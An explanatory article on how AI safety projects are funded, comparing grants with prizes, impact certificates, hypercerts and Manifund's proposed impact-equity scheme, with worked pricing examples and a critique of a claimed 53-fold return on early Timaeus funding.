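# Impact markets and prizes as ways to fund AI safety projects

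## How AI safety projects are paid for, and what is hard about it

Impact markets and prizes are ways of paying for work according to what it achieves. In an impact market, a project sells shares in the good it will do. Investors fund the work by buying these shares, and a philanthropic funder may later buy the shares from them if the work proves valuable. With a prize, a sponsor simply promises money to whoever meets a stated target. Some funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed both as alternatives to grants, which fund most of the field today.

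AI safety projects do many different kinds of work. The grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) include Timaeus ($276,000), which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, and METR ($548,000), which tests what new AI models can do. The list also includes MATS, which trains new researchers, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on what governments should do about AI.

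Most AI safety projects have no customers. Once a team publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, anyone can use it for free, and the public it protects has no practical way to pay for its share of the benefit. AI companies could pay, but an evaluator that depends on fees from the company whose models it tests has a reason to be lenient. Many projects are also legally charities, so they have no shares to sell. In *What happened to impact markets*, the staff of Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, count METR and MATS among the nonprofits that do much of the field's great work. The money therefore comes mostly from donors, and mostly as grants.

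### The ordinary grant

A grant is money that a funder pays before the work is done. A team first applies, explaining what it wants to do, who will do it and what it will cost. The funder's evaluators read the application, often talk to the applicants and to people who know them, and recommend an amount. The funder then approves the grant and sends the money, sometimes to an established charity that hosts the project. If the work fails, the funder does not get the money back, and its main remedy is to turn down the team's next application.

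Getting a grant can be slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on April 22, and it planned to announce recommendations in September. A round takes six to eight months, according to the fund, and the main payments come at the end. To shorten the wait, people the fund calls speculators can approve a smaller early payment, which most organisations receive within a month of approval.

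The judging is elaborate. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for every application, then debated and revised their estimates. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to rely on each evaluator. Software used these inputs to propose funding amounts, and Tallinn could make final adjustments. The round resulted in $34.3 million of recommended funding.

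Other funders move faster. At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

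Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, listed several complaints about grantmaking in notes for a talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), including that funders budget grants "to cost, not value". A team that needs $200,000 for a year's work gets about $200,000, whether the result turns out to be worth nothing or many millions. *What's wrong with grantmaking* criticizes how much a single application has to cover. Applicants must work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it and put themselves forward to run it, and the evaluator has to judge all of that at once.

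Grants are push funding, in which the funder chooses people and pays them before they start. In pull funding, the funder pays for results and often leaves open who will produce them. Prizes are pull funding, and so is buying impact certificates (transferable claims to the credit for a piece of work) after the work is done. With pull funding, the funder doesn't pay for failures. But researchers need salaries and computing time long before they have results, so someone else has to put up the money and risk losing it, and the various schemes differ largely in who that is.

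### Who pays, as of late 2026

AI safety received little funding until recently. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By its own count, Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

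The table lists nine funders, with figures from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026. Its compiler warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The last column gives the number of full-time staff who work on AI safety grants.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $400M | $1B | 70 |
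| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, mainly with Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant round with several donors | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |
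| Manifund | Open platform for donors and regrantors | $6M | $6M | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small, fast grants | $0 | $4M | 1 |

These rows add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but the totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The compiler's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own $351 million, probably because they define AI safety differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own total for 2025 was $34.9 million, close to the table's figure, though some of it went to causes other than AI. The fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones. The compiler extrapolated it from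 $130 million in grants so far, and the programme behind it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Manifund is small but relevant here because it runs experiments with impact markets. Much of its AI safety money goes through regrantors, individuals who are given a budget to grant at their own discretion. This explains how Manifund, with one full-time employee, made 234 grants in 2025, compared with 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving, according to the bulletin. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and roughly $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving.

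The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individual researchers and new projects, is closing. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it had few rivals in AI safety when it started in 2017, but other funders have since set up high-volume programmes. Its parent organisation has opened a replacement with a full-time team. Lundin (2026) writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the new fund will provide early, fast funding that is "tolerant of failure", betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive.

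Most of that money would come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. It went public on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the charitable commitments attached to its shares. Anthropic has put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of November 23. Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three to one. The pledges and matches together are worth roughly $70 billion at the same price. The seven founders have promised 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price. The company's filing describes the founders' promises as voluntary and revocable.

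Very little of this money is available yet. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the share sale, and the founders cannot sell for up to a year. Employees may also put their gifts in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying the money out. No one has said how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the founders have not chosen recipients, and that charities working on everything from global health to animal welfare hope for a part. It also cites an estimate, which it calls "napkin math", by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even a small share would be enough to change the field. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund and the employee money combined would be about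 $1.4 billion, or four fifths of what all nine funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

OpenAI is further behind. Its foundation already holds a large stake in the company and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026.

### Too few people to judge projects

The staff column of the table adds up to 107 people. At Coefficient Giving, $1 billion a year across 70 people is about $14 million per person, and the organisation says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of its staff, makes the same case at length and mentions that the organisation had extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. The post was meant to recruit staff, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but a funder gains little by saying publicly that it cannot keep up.

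The shortage's effect on projects is less clear. A funder with more money than time can make larger grants, as Coefficient Giving has done. Most of its grants of over $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks were made in 2026. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is its largest AI safety grant so far. A $50,000 application may take nearly as many hours to judge as one for $5 million, so the shortage probably most affects small projects by people whom no evaluator knows. Regrantors and small fast funds exist partly to support these projects. Advocates of pull funding would go further and leave some of the selection to investors, or base it on projects' results.

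### Funder chicken

Suppose two funders both like a project that needs $50,000. If one pays, the project happens and the other can spend its $50,000 on something else, so each has a reason to wait. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund's staff call this "funder chicken" and contrast it with venture capital, where investors race because a slow investor may lose the chance to buy shares.

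Donors sometimes have good reason to wait and see whether another funder will pay for a project. A careful donor cares about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the payment and what would have happened without it. If another funder is certain to pay, that difference is close to zero. But when no funder is certain to pay, founders spend months raising money, and some projects start late or never start.

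Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Manifund, which would benefit from a move towards markets, gives no count of the projects that have suffered. A commenter on its post recalled that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had admitted they were less likely to back a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to pay for it, which is suggestive but second-hand. However, Coefficient Giving points out that many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from a second funder can let them accept about another dollar from the largest one. That should make smaller donors keener to pay, though it does less for a new project that has no large funder yet.

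### No reward for being early

A donor who spots a good charity early may gain a better reputation but doesn't get the donated money back, unlike an investor who spots a good company early and ends up with more money to invest.

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, which began as a plan for six months of research. Manifund's regrantors provided its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received the $160 million.

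*When you donate can matter more than where* calculates what the regrantors, who got nothing back, would have made if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, a fifth of Resolution's grant, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold increase, which would have turned the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on regranting altogether.

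Manifund's figure of $7.6 million is generous. It assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself each year, but ignores that each new sale shrinks the stakes of earlier holders. If the fraction were a fifth, three further rounds would cut the early stake to about half its size, and its value to $3.9 million. Manifund also picked its best case in hindsight, and it measures success by how much a later funder paid rather than how much good the research did. The basic complaint still holds, though, because several people showed good judgment in 2023 and nothing in the grant system gave them more money to use it with.

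The reader who recalled what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had admitted also suggested a small fix. A small funder gives a project $50,000 immediately, and if Coefficient Giving later grants the project $500,000, $50,000 of that goes back to the small funder. The small funder would then want to back exactly the projects it expects Coefficient Giving to fund, and could reuse the money when it was right. But it would only get back what it had put in. If Coefficient Giving later funded one in three of its projects, the small funder would recover a third of its money in the first cycle and soon run out, unless the successful projects paid back more than it had given them.

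## Impact certificates and the retroactive funder

An impact certificate is something an early backer of a project can sell to a later funder. Suppose a small funder spends $50,000 on each of three projects and receives the whole certificate for each. Two of the projects fail. A larger funder decides that the third was worth $250,000 and buys its certificate for that amount. The small funder has spent $150,000 and now has $250,000 for its next projects.

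The larger funder in this example is a retroactive funder, which pays for work once it can see the results. A retroactive impact market is an impact market whose investors count on such a buyer.

### What a certificate covers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the basic rules in a forum post, *Certificates of impact* (2014). Under his proposal, anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it and announce that they own the certificate. A line at the end of a blog post would be enough. Buyers should treat a certificate as valid only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate covers the same work. They should pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the work happen. For example, a donor who would spend $100 to do a good deed should be equally willing to pay $100 for someone else's certificate for that deed.

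The buyer gets credit for the work and any money someone later pays for it, but no vote on how the team runs the project. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022), a post on the practical details, argues against voting rights because they would be extremely hard to enforce. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was hoping to run his own grants programme as an impact market.

Credit is awkward to sell. Alexander points out that if a biologist cures malaria and sells the certificate, Harvard will still want to hire the biologist, not the buyer. Founders could sell only the credit for funding the work and keep the credit for doing it, or they could follow a norm of selling part of the certificate, such as half, and keeping the rest permanently. An investor who plans to resell has little use for the credit anyway and cares mainly about what share of the later payment they can buy.

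### Selling the same impact twice

A team could sell one investor a certificate for "our research in 2027" and another a certificate for "our tool for detecting deception in models", even though the tool was all it worked on that year. If a funder then paid for the tool, both investors would expect the money. Christiano left buyers to trust the issuer, as grantmakers already do.

The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) tried to make such overlaps visible with a standard format, the hypercert. A draft white paper defines it by six fields. The example in the table is invented.

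| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Contributors | The three members of the team |
| Scope of work | The deception-detection tool, except its user guide |
| Time of work | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Scope of impact | All effects |
| Time of impact | From January 1, 2027, with no end date |
| Rights of the owners | To display their support publicly and receive later payments for the work |

The fields together define what a hypercert covers, and no two hypercerts may overlap. The team could sell its 2028 work on the tool separately because the dates differ. Owners can split a hypercert into smaller ones or merge several into one, but no one can withdraw a claim once it exists. A final buyer can retire a hypercert so that nobody can sell it again. Sellers can limit which benefits a hypercert covers, for example by selling a forest's effect on carbon dioxide separately from its effect on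 wildlife, but they can't exclude harms.

A hypercert records what work was done, not how much good it did. In the white paper's example, it covers the protection of 200 trees. The owners might estimate that the trees removed five tons of carbon dioxide, while an auditor who finds that some are unhealthy might estimate four. Both estimates stay on record, and a funder decides which to believe.

The 2023 version of a hypercert was a blockchain token. In 2025 the foundation moved hypercerts to AT Protocol, the open data network behind the social media site Bluesky, as its update *The Moment is Ripe for Hypercerts* describes. A hypercert is now a signed public record and, in the words of Hypercerts' introduction, "not a token". Payment platforms can attach receipts that show who funded the work. But according to Hypercerts' *FAQ*, nobody can yet fund a hypercert on a blockchain. Hypercerts'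 *Funding & Value Flow* describes plans to let issuers freeze a record and then turn it, only once, into a tradable token.

That last rule would stop a team from selling one record twice, but the team could still write two records about the same work. Hypercerts' *Defining Work Scopes* acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce the ban on overlaps. The protocol relies on issuers to describe their work with the same tags and on applications to check for conflicts, so buyers still have to trust the issuer or the platform that lists the certificate. This may be good enough in a field as small as AI safety, since a funder about to pay $1 million can ask the team what else it has sold.

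### From Christiano to Buterin

Christiano wanted to let altruists use prices. One person may be able to do a project, another may want to pay for it, and a third may know whether it is good, but they have no easy way to make a deal. In his main example, investors pay to develop a malaria vaccine, receive the certificate and sell it to a philanthropist who cares about malaria.

He also showed that grants and prizes both fit into the scheme. A funder that pays for the work in advance and receives the certificate has made a grant. If a team funds its own work and a philanthropist buys the certificate afterwards, this works much like a prize. A funder could also combine the two, buying part of the certificate early at a discount and more of it later. Any philanthropist could buy, at a price that reflected their own values and beliefs; Christiano did not plan for one large buyer. He said little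 about how such a market would get started, though he and Katja Grace tried buying certificates themselves in 2015.

In July 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a design that starts with the funder, called retroactive public goods funding. He developed it with the team behind Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum. EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* describes an organisation called the Results Oracle, which its members run through blockchain software. The Oracle rewards the most valuable finished projects. It can pay the people who did the work directly, or it can offer to buy tokens that represent the project at a fixed price. The offer sets a floor for the token's price and lets anyone who bought tokens earlier sell them to the Oracle. Until the Oracle decides, the token's price serves as a forecast of the reward.

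According to Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, Buterin argued that people can agree on what was useful more easily than they can predict what will be. Optimism went on to build the part of the scheme that pays for past work. In its second round, 69 voters divided 10 million of the network's OP tokens among projects that had supported its software, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2*. According to a statement in P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, the plan was always for projects that needed money to sell tokens to speculators early on. Yet Owocki, who writes for the crypto funding platform Gitcoin and is keen on retroactive funding, still lists the timing of payments among its unsolved problems.

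### One round, step by step

A round starts when a retroactive funder announces what kind of work it wants to buy, how much it might pay and when it will decide. Founders then post proposals on a platform. On Manifund, each proposal includes the least money the team needs to go ahead.

Investors bid for shares in an auction that typically lasts a week or two. Each bid combines a sum of money with a valuation, the price of all the project's shares together. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of a team that needs at least $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. It receives four bids:

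- $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000
- $3,000 at a valuation of $8,000
- $2,000 at a valuation of $6,000
- $3,000 at a valuation of $5,000

The platform accepts bids from the highest valuation down until it has sold all the shares, and everyone pays the price of the lowest accepted bid. Here the first three bids are enough to buy the whole project at $6,000. The second investor gets half the shares for $3,000, a better deal than at the $8,000 they bid, and the fourth investor gets nothing. If the bids had added up to less than $5,000, the platform would have taken no one's money and the project would not have gone ahead.

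Investors may trade their shares while the team does the work. Suppose the model helps hospitals prepare for a pandemic, and a foundation values the project at $18,000 and offers to buy all the shares. The investor who paid $3,000 for half of them receives $9,000. If the model had failed, the foundation would have bought nothing and the investors would have lost their money.

For legal reasons, Manifund lets investors use profits from certificates, such as this $6,000, only for charity. They can put the money into another project or give it to a nonprofit, but they can't withdraw it. Manifund also admits only accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year. The lawyer Alexander consulted regarded certificates as unregistered securities, which sellers in the United States can offer to such investors.

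### Shares, pots and buyers

Alexander works through the main choices in setting the rules of a round. In the simplest version, one investor buys the whole certificate, but that investor needs to have all the money. Splitting the certificate into shares lets in smaller investors, but the project may then raise too little to go ahead. Suppose a charity needs $500,000 to build a medicine factory and another $500,000 to make the medicine. If it sells only $400,000 of shares, it can't build the factory, and the investors lose everything. An assurance contract solves this by committing each investor to pay only if the others together put up enough, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Manifund's minimum works the same way.

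If a charity sells the same shares to fund a project and its expansion, a failed expansion can cost the project's early investors money. In another of his examples, a charity can cure malaria in Senegal for $1 million, or in all of West Africa for $10 million. One investor believes in the Senegal project but not the expansion and buys $1 million of shares, then others buy $9 million more. The Senegal project does $5 million of good and the expansion does none. If the funder pays $5 million and all the shares are alike, the first investor gets a tenth of it, $500,000, and loses half the investment despite being right about both the project and the expansion. The charity can avoid this by selling separate certificates for Senegal and the expansion.

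The funder has to choose between a fixed pot and an open-ended promise to pay. A fixed pot of $1 million, for example, is easy to budget for, but the return on one project depends on how much people invest in all the others. On average, investors break even if they put in $1 million altogether, but get back only ten cents on the dollar if they put in $10 million. The funder could cap total investment at $1 million, but this would limit the number of projects, and successful projects would still be underpaid in a year with many of them.

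With an open promise, the funder agrees to buy every project that is good enough, so investors only have to judge their own projects. The funder must be very rich compared with the market, and investors must trust it to stay interested. Alexander imagines a new chief executive who funds only two thirds as many projects, or gives up on tropical diseases altogether. One of the two large funders he had in mind, the Future Fund, shut down later in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, FTX, collapsed.

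Several independent buyers would have to compete with one another, and investors would depend less on any one of them. A single buyer, by contrast, can play investors off against one another. Buterin's price floor helps investors bargain, because a funder that values a project at $5 million has to pay $50,000 to anyone who offers it a 1% share. Competition is harder to arrange in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money and many of the other funders have similar views about what is valuable. Alexander thought such close-knit funders might act almost like a cartel without meaning to. He ended up favouring shares with an assurance contract and a few very large funders, which seems about the best the field could manage now.

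### Pricing a $100,000 project

Suppose a team needs $100,000 to build an interpretability tool, software that helps researchers understand what happens inside a neural network. The tool has a 20% chance of success. A funder has promised to pay $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

An investor who puts in $100,000 and wants an expected return of 25% needs to get back $125,000 on average. The payment comes only one time in five, so the investor must receive five times as much, $625,000, when the tool succeeds. That is 62.5% of the $1 million payment, so the investor takes 62.5% of the shares, which values all the shares at $160,000. The founders keep the other 37.5%, worth $375,000 if the tool succeeds.

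The same calculation works for any project:

valuation = chance of payment × payout ÷ (1 + required return)

share sold = money needed ÷ valuation

The valuation depends heavily on the investor's estimates of the chances. The table changes only those estimates and keeps the $1 million payout and the 25% return fixed.

| Investor's view | Valuation | Share the investor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of success | $240,000 | 41.7% |
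| 20% chance of success | $160,000 | 62.5% |
| 20% chance of success, but the funder pays for only two thirds of successes | $107,000 | 93.8% |
| 10% chance of success | $80,000 | No deal |

In the third row, the founders have to give up almost their entire stake because of doubts about the funder, though their own prospects have not changed. In the last row, all the shares together are worth less than the team needs. The project cannot be financed once the chance of payment falls below 12.5%.

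An investor who backs ten such projects, each with an independent 20% chance of paying off, will lose everything about 11% of the time. Many investors would want more than 25% to take that risk. A donor investing charity dollars, however, might be content to get the money back on average, and would then need only half the shares, at a valuation of $200,000.

### When the funder gains

The funder pays $1 million one time in five, so it expects to pay $200,000 for a project it could have funded with a $100,000 grant. The lowest payout it could promise that would still work is $625,000, at which the investor takes all the shares and the founders earn only the salaries in their budget. Even then, the funder expects to pay $125,000, which is $25,000 more than the grant.

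The investor charges the extra $25,000 for taking the risk. A large funder gets little in return, because it makes hundreds of grants and can easily bear the failure of one. Apart from any interest it earns while waiting, the funder gains only if investors choose better projects than it would or save it the work of vetting them.

First, investors may choose projects better than the funder does. If one in ten of the funder's own $100,000 grants succeeds, it spends $1 million per success. If one in five of the investors' projects succeeds, the funder can buy each success for as little as $625,000 and save $375,000. At a payout of $1 million, it breaks even. But a funder whose own picks succeed 20% of the time spends only $500,000 per success and should keep making grants. At the lowest workable payout, buying successes is cheaper than making grants only if the funder's own success rate is below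 16%. In general, the funder can save money only if the investors' success rate exceeds its own by a larger proportion than the return they demand.

Alexander makes the same point with malaria projects that cost $1 million each. The funder picks a successful project a quarter of the time, so it spends $4 million per success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million, so any price between those amounts for a successful project leaves both better off. The example assumes the investor only needs to break even. If the investor required a 25% return, the lowest price would rise to $2.5 million.

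If the funder knows who has better judgment, it can make them regrantors instead. If 20% of their grants succeeded, each interpretability tool would cost the funder $500,000, compared with $625,000 through the market. A market makes more sense when the funder can't tell in advance who has good judgment, because investors with poor judgment lose their own money.

Saving on vetting can make the market worthwhile for the funder even when investors choose projects no better than it does. The lowest workable payout costs the funder $25,000 more per project than a grant. If the funder reviews five applications for every one it accepts, and each review costs $5,000 in staff time, the market would save it $25,000 per funded project, minus the cost of judging the finished work. A funder short of staff might value those hours at more than it pays for them. At a payout of $1 million, however, vetting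 would have to cost $100,000 per funded project for the funder to break even.

Certificates are a poor way to pay for projects that everyone already expects to succeed. If the tool had a 90% chance of success, grants would cost the funder about $111,000 per success. With certificates and a promised payout of $1 million, the funder would pay nine times as much. The difference would go to the founders if they auctioned their shares, or to the first investors to buy if the founders sold all the shares for the $100,000 they needed. Alexander gives an example from AI safety of an excellent researcher who earned an ordinary six-figure salary but whose work big foundations might value at $10 million a year. A successful impact market might make the foundations pay more than ten times as much for the same research.

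Christiano saw this problem in 2014. People who would have done the work anyway, or could do it very cheaply, could sell their certificates at the going price, and the first funders to join would suffer most. He guessed that the good projects certificates brought about would outweigh the overpayment. Alexander considered limiting what founders could earn. Investors would compete to supply the full $1 million for a malaria project in return for the smallest share. If the winner asked for 21% and the funder valued the result at $5 million, the investor would receive $1.05 million. The founders would keep the other 79% only as a mark of credit. Alexander called the idea a hack, since founders would have little reason to bargain hard for shares they could never sell.

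A funder can avoid much of the overpayment by making grants to the obvious projects first and promising to buy certificates only for the rest. The Hypercerts Foundation likewise recommends grants or payments for completed milestones when waiting would reveal nothing new about a project's value.

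## Markets that price impact before the results are in

Retroactive impact markets depend on a funder that investors trust to pay later. An ex-ante ("beforehand") impact market is meant to work without such a funder. People buy claims on a project while the work is under way, at prices that reflect the impact they expect, and a final buyer may never appear.

### What "ex-ante" can mean

People use the term "ex-ante" in different ways, and many proposals of this kind never use it. The team that needs $100,000 to build an interpretability tool could raise the money in at least three ways that someone might call ex-ante.

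A project team could sell investors a share of any prize it later wins. ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's grants programme, offered this in 2024. According to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs*, some applicants received ordinary grants, and the rest could raise money this way on Manifund. The investors set a price before the results are in, but they are counting on someone to pay afterwards, so this is the first half of a retroactive round.

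A donor could instead buy the certificate from the team for $100,000 and keep it, without expecting the money back. The certificate records who paid, and its price gives some idea of how much good the donor expected the tool to do. Paul Christiano's original scheme treats an ordinary grant this way.

The team could also sell impact equity, a share of the credit for everything the organisation has done and will do. Nobody has committed to buying the share later. Aceso Under Glass' *Impact Shares For Speculative Projects* (2022) describes a small early attempt. Its author and a friend, Jasen Murray, were starting a project on how science works before a field has settled methods. Their plans were too vague for a grant application, and impact certificates weren't an easy fit either, so they negotiated their own system of shares. They issued shares as they went, with no fixed total, and chose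 not to make the terms binding.

Some designers of impact markets use "ex ante" differently, to describe a rule that retroactive funders should judge finished work partly by what people could have expected of it beforehand. The rule is meant to discourage harmful gambles and has little to do with when shares go on sale.

Alexander acknowledged the missing buyer when Manifund's first market opened. He told readers they could list any charitable project there, but that nobody, including him, could explain how the project's shares would ever make money.

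### Manifund's proposal

In 2026 Manifund's staff proposed impact equity as a way to fund AI safety nonprofits in general. Donors would receive equity for their gifts, which they could hold or sell to a later funder. All the money would stay charitable, as it does in Manifund's certificate rounds.

The staff argue that this makes a committed final buyer less necessary. An investor who wants a profit won't buy without some chance of selling, but a donor may be happy just to own equity worth more than it cost, and to boast about it. When asked who the final buyers would be, the staff respond by asking who the final buyers are in the stock market. They still hope that some funders will buy shares in past work, because otherwise good early donors would have no new money to give.

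Nobody has run such a market for several years, so Manifund built a demonstration that imagines someone had. The site, impact-exchange.org, covers five nonprofits: Timaeus, MATS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Manifund collected the public records of donations to each one, grouped them by year and applied the same rule to all five:

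- The organisation starts with 1 million shares.
- In its first year, called year 0, it issues enough new shares for that year's donors to own a fifth of the total.
- In year 1 the new donors get a sixth, in year 2 a seventh, and in year t a fraction of 1/(t + 5).
- Donors who give in the same year divide the new shares in proportion to their gifts.

Manifund illustrates the rule with an imaginary Widget Research Institute. In its first year the institute raises $1 million, $200,000 from Aria and $800,000 from Ben. In return it issues 250,000 shares, a fifth of the new total of 1.25 million, so the whole institute is valued at $5 million. The next year Charlie gives $1.5 million for a sixth, which raises the valuation to $9 million.

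| Holder | Shares | Stake in year 0 | Value in year 0 | Stake in year 1 | Value in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | 1,000,000 | 80% | $4 million | 66.7% | $6 million |
| Aria | 50,000 | 4% | $200,000 | 3.3% | $300,000 |
| Ben | 200,000 | 16% | $800,000 | 13.3% | $1.2 million |
| Charlie | 250,000 | – | – | 16.7% | $1.5 million |

Aria and Ben now own smaller fractions of the institute, but their shares are worth 50% more.

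Manifund took the opening figure of 20% from startups, which often sell about that much in an early round. It also offers a rough justification. If a donor gives a new charity $1 million and the charity does $1 million worth of good in each of the next five years, a fifth of the total is $1 million, so the donor breaks even, but only if the charity never raises money again. If it holds a round in each of the five years, the first donor's stake shrinks to a ninth, worth about $556,000.

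The fraction falls each year because equity covers past impact as well as future impact. The longer a charity has been running, the less this year's donations add to its lifetime impact. Manifund suggests the rule only as a default, and expects charities and donors to negotiate their own terms in a real market.

### What the rule rewards

The falling fraction makes the arithmetic simple. The organisation issues exactly 250,000 new shares every year. Going from 1.25 million shares to 1.5 million gives the newcomers a sixth, going from 1.5 million to 1.75 million gives them a seventh, and so on. This leads to three formulas:

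shares after the round in year t = 250,000 × (t + 5)

valuation in year t = money raised in year t × (t + 5)

value of an old gift = gift × money raised this year ÷ money raised in the year of the gift

The last formula shows that an early donor's return depends only on how this year's fundraising compares with fundraising in the year of the gift. Aria's shares gained 50% because the institute raised $1 million in year 0 and $1.5 million in year 1.

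The two results Manifund highlights are ratios of this kind. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $343,000 in 2022, and Manifund values that stake at more than $4 million, so MATS's annual fundraising must have grown about twelvefold. In 2017 a programme called EA Grants gave $86,000 to what became Lightcone. That stake was worth $6.5 million at its peak, about 76 times the original grant.

Grants usually cover what a team needs to spend, so a price derived from grants largely tracks the size of the budget. If an organisation raises $1 million every year for ten years, its valuation rises from $5 million to $14 million, but its donors gain nothing, even if it makes a major discovery in year 3. If it learns to do the same work at half the cost and asks for half as much money, its donors' shares lose half their value. The price would be higher if a team needed computing time for large experiments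 than if it found a clever way to avoid them.

The rule rewards giving in a year when donations are low, which isn't always an early year. Each year's donors split 250,000 shares, whether they gave $100,000 or $100 million in total. They all pay the same price, so someone who commits in January gets no better terms than someone who waits until December to see who else has given. Manifund wants markets to stop funders from waiting for one another, but this rule does so only from one year to the next. Under negotiated terms, the January donor could ask for a lower price.

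When funding for the field grows, almost every donor looks skilled. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. If an organisation's fundraising grew at the same rate, a donor who backed it in 2024 would show a sixfold return. To identify donors with good judgment, the site would have to compare each donor's return with the field's growth, much as investors compare a fund with a stock index.

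Missing donation records can make a loss look like a gain. Manifund found complete donation data surprisingly hard to get, and some large funders, including Longview and Macroscopic, generally don't publish their grants. If the Widget Research Institute had received another $1 million in unreported donations in its first year, its fundraising would have fallen from $2 million to $1.5 million. Aria's stake would be down 25%, but the public records would show it up 50%.

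### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund claims that its regrantors' $143,000 for Timaeus would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. The claim uses the same ratio, which is a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant divided by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023.

*When you donate can matter more than where* assumes that "the amount of impact equity sold is constant". If this means the same number of shares each year, as on the demonstration site, dilution does not reduce the $7.6 million figure. Selling a fifth of Timaeus every year would instead have cut it to $3.9 million. The calculation also leaves out an advantage the regrantors would have had from committing early. It gives them the same price as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which came in that autumn, although they committed their money in August 2023, before Timaeus had announced its launch.

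The 20% credited to Timaeus is the weak point. Manifund calls it conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution's launch announcement lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By headcount, Timaeus should get 57%. But Resolution is a new organisation with a much broader programme, and its head, Geoffrey Irving, came from the British institute. When two companies merge, their owners negotiate how much of the new company each side gets, but nobody did this for Timaeus, so Manifund had to guess.

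According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs.

| Money credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About $3.8 million, its own known fundraising in 2025 | 6 times | $0.9 million |
| 10% of $160 million | 27 times | $3.8 million |
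| 20% of the $108 million base | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| 20% of $160 million | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 57% of $160 million | 152 times | $21.8 million |

The first row is the sum of Coefficient Giving's two grants in 2025 and the $276,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. A sixfold return in two years is very good but far below 53-fold. Most of the claimed gain comes from a single grant and a guess about how to divide it.

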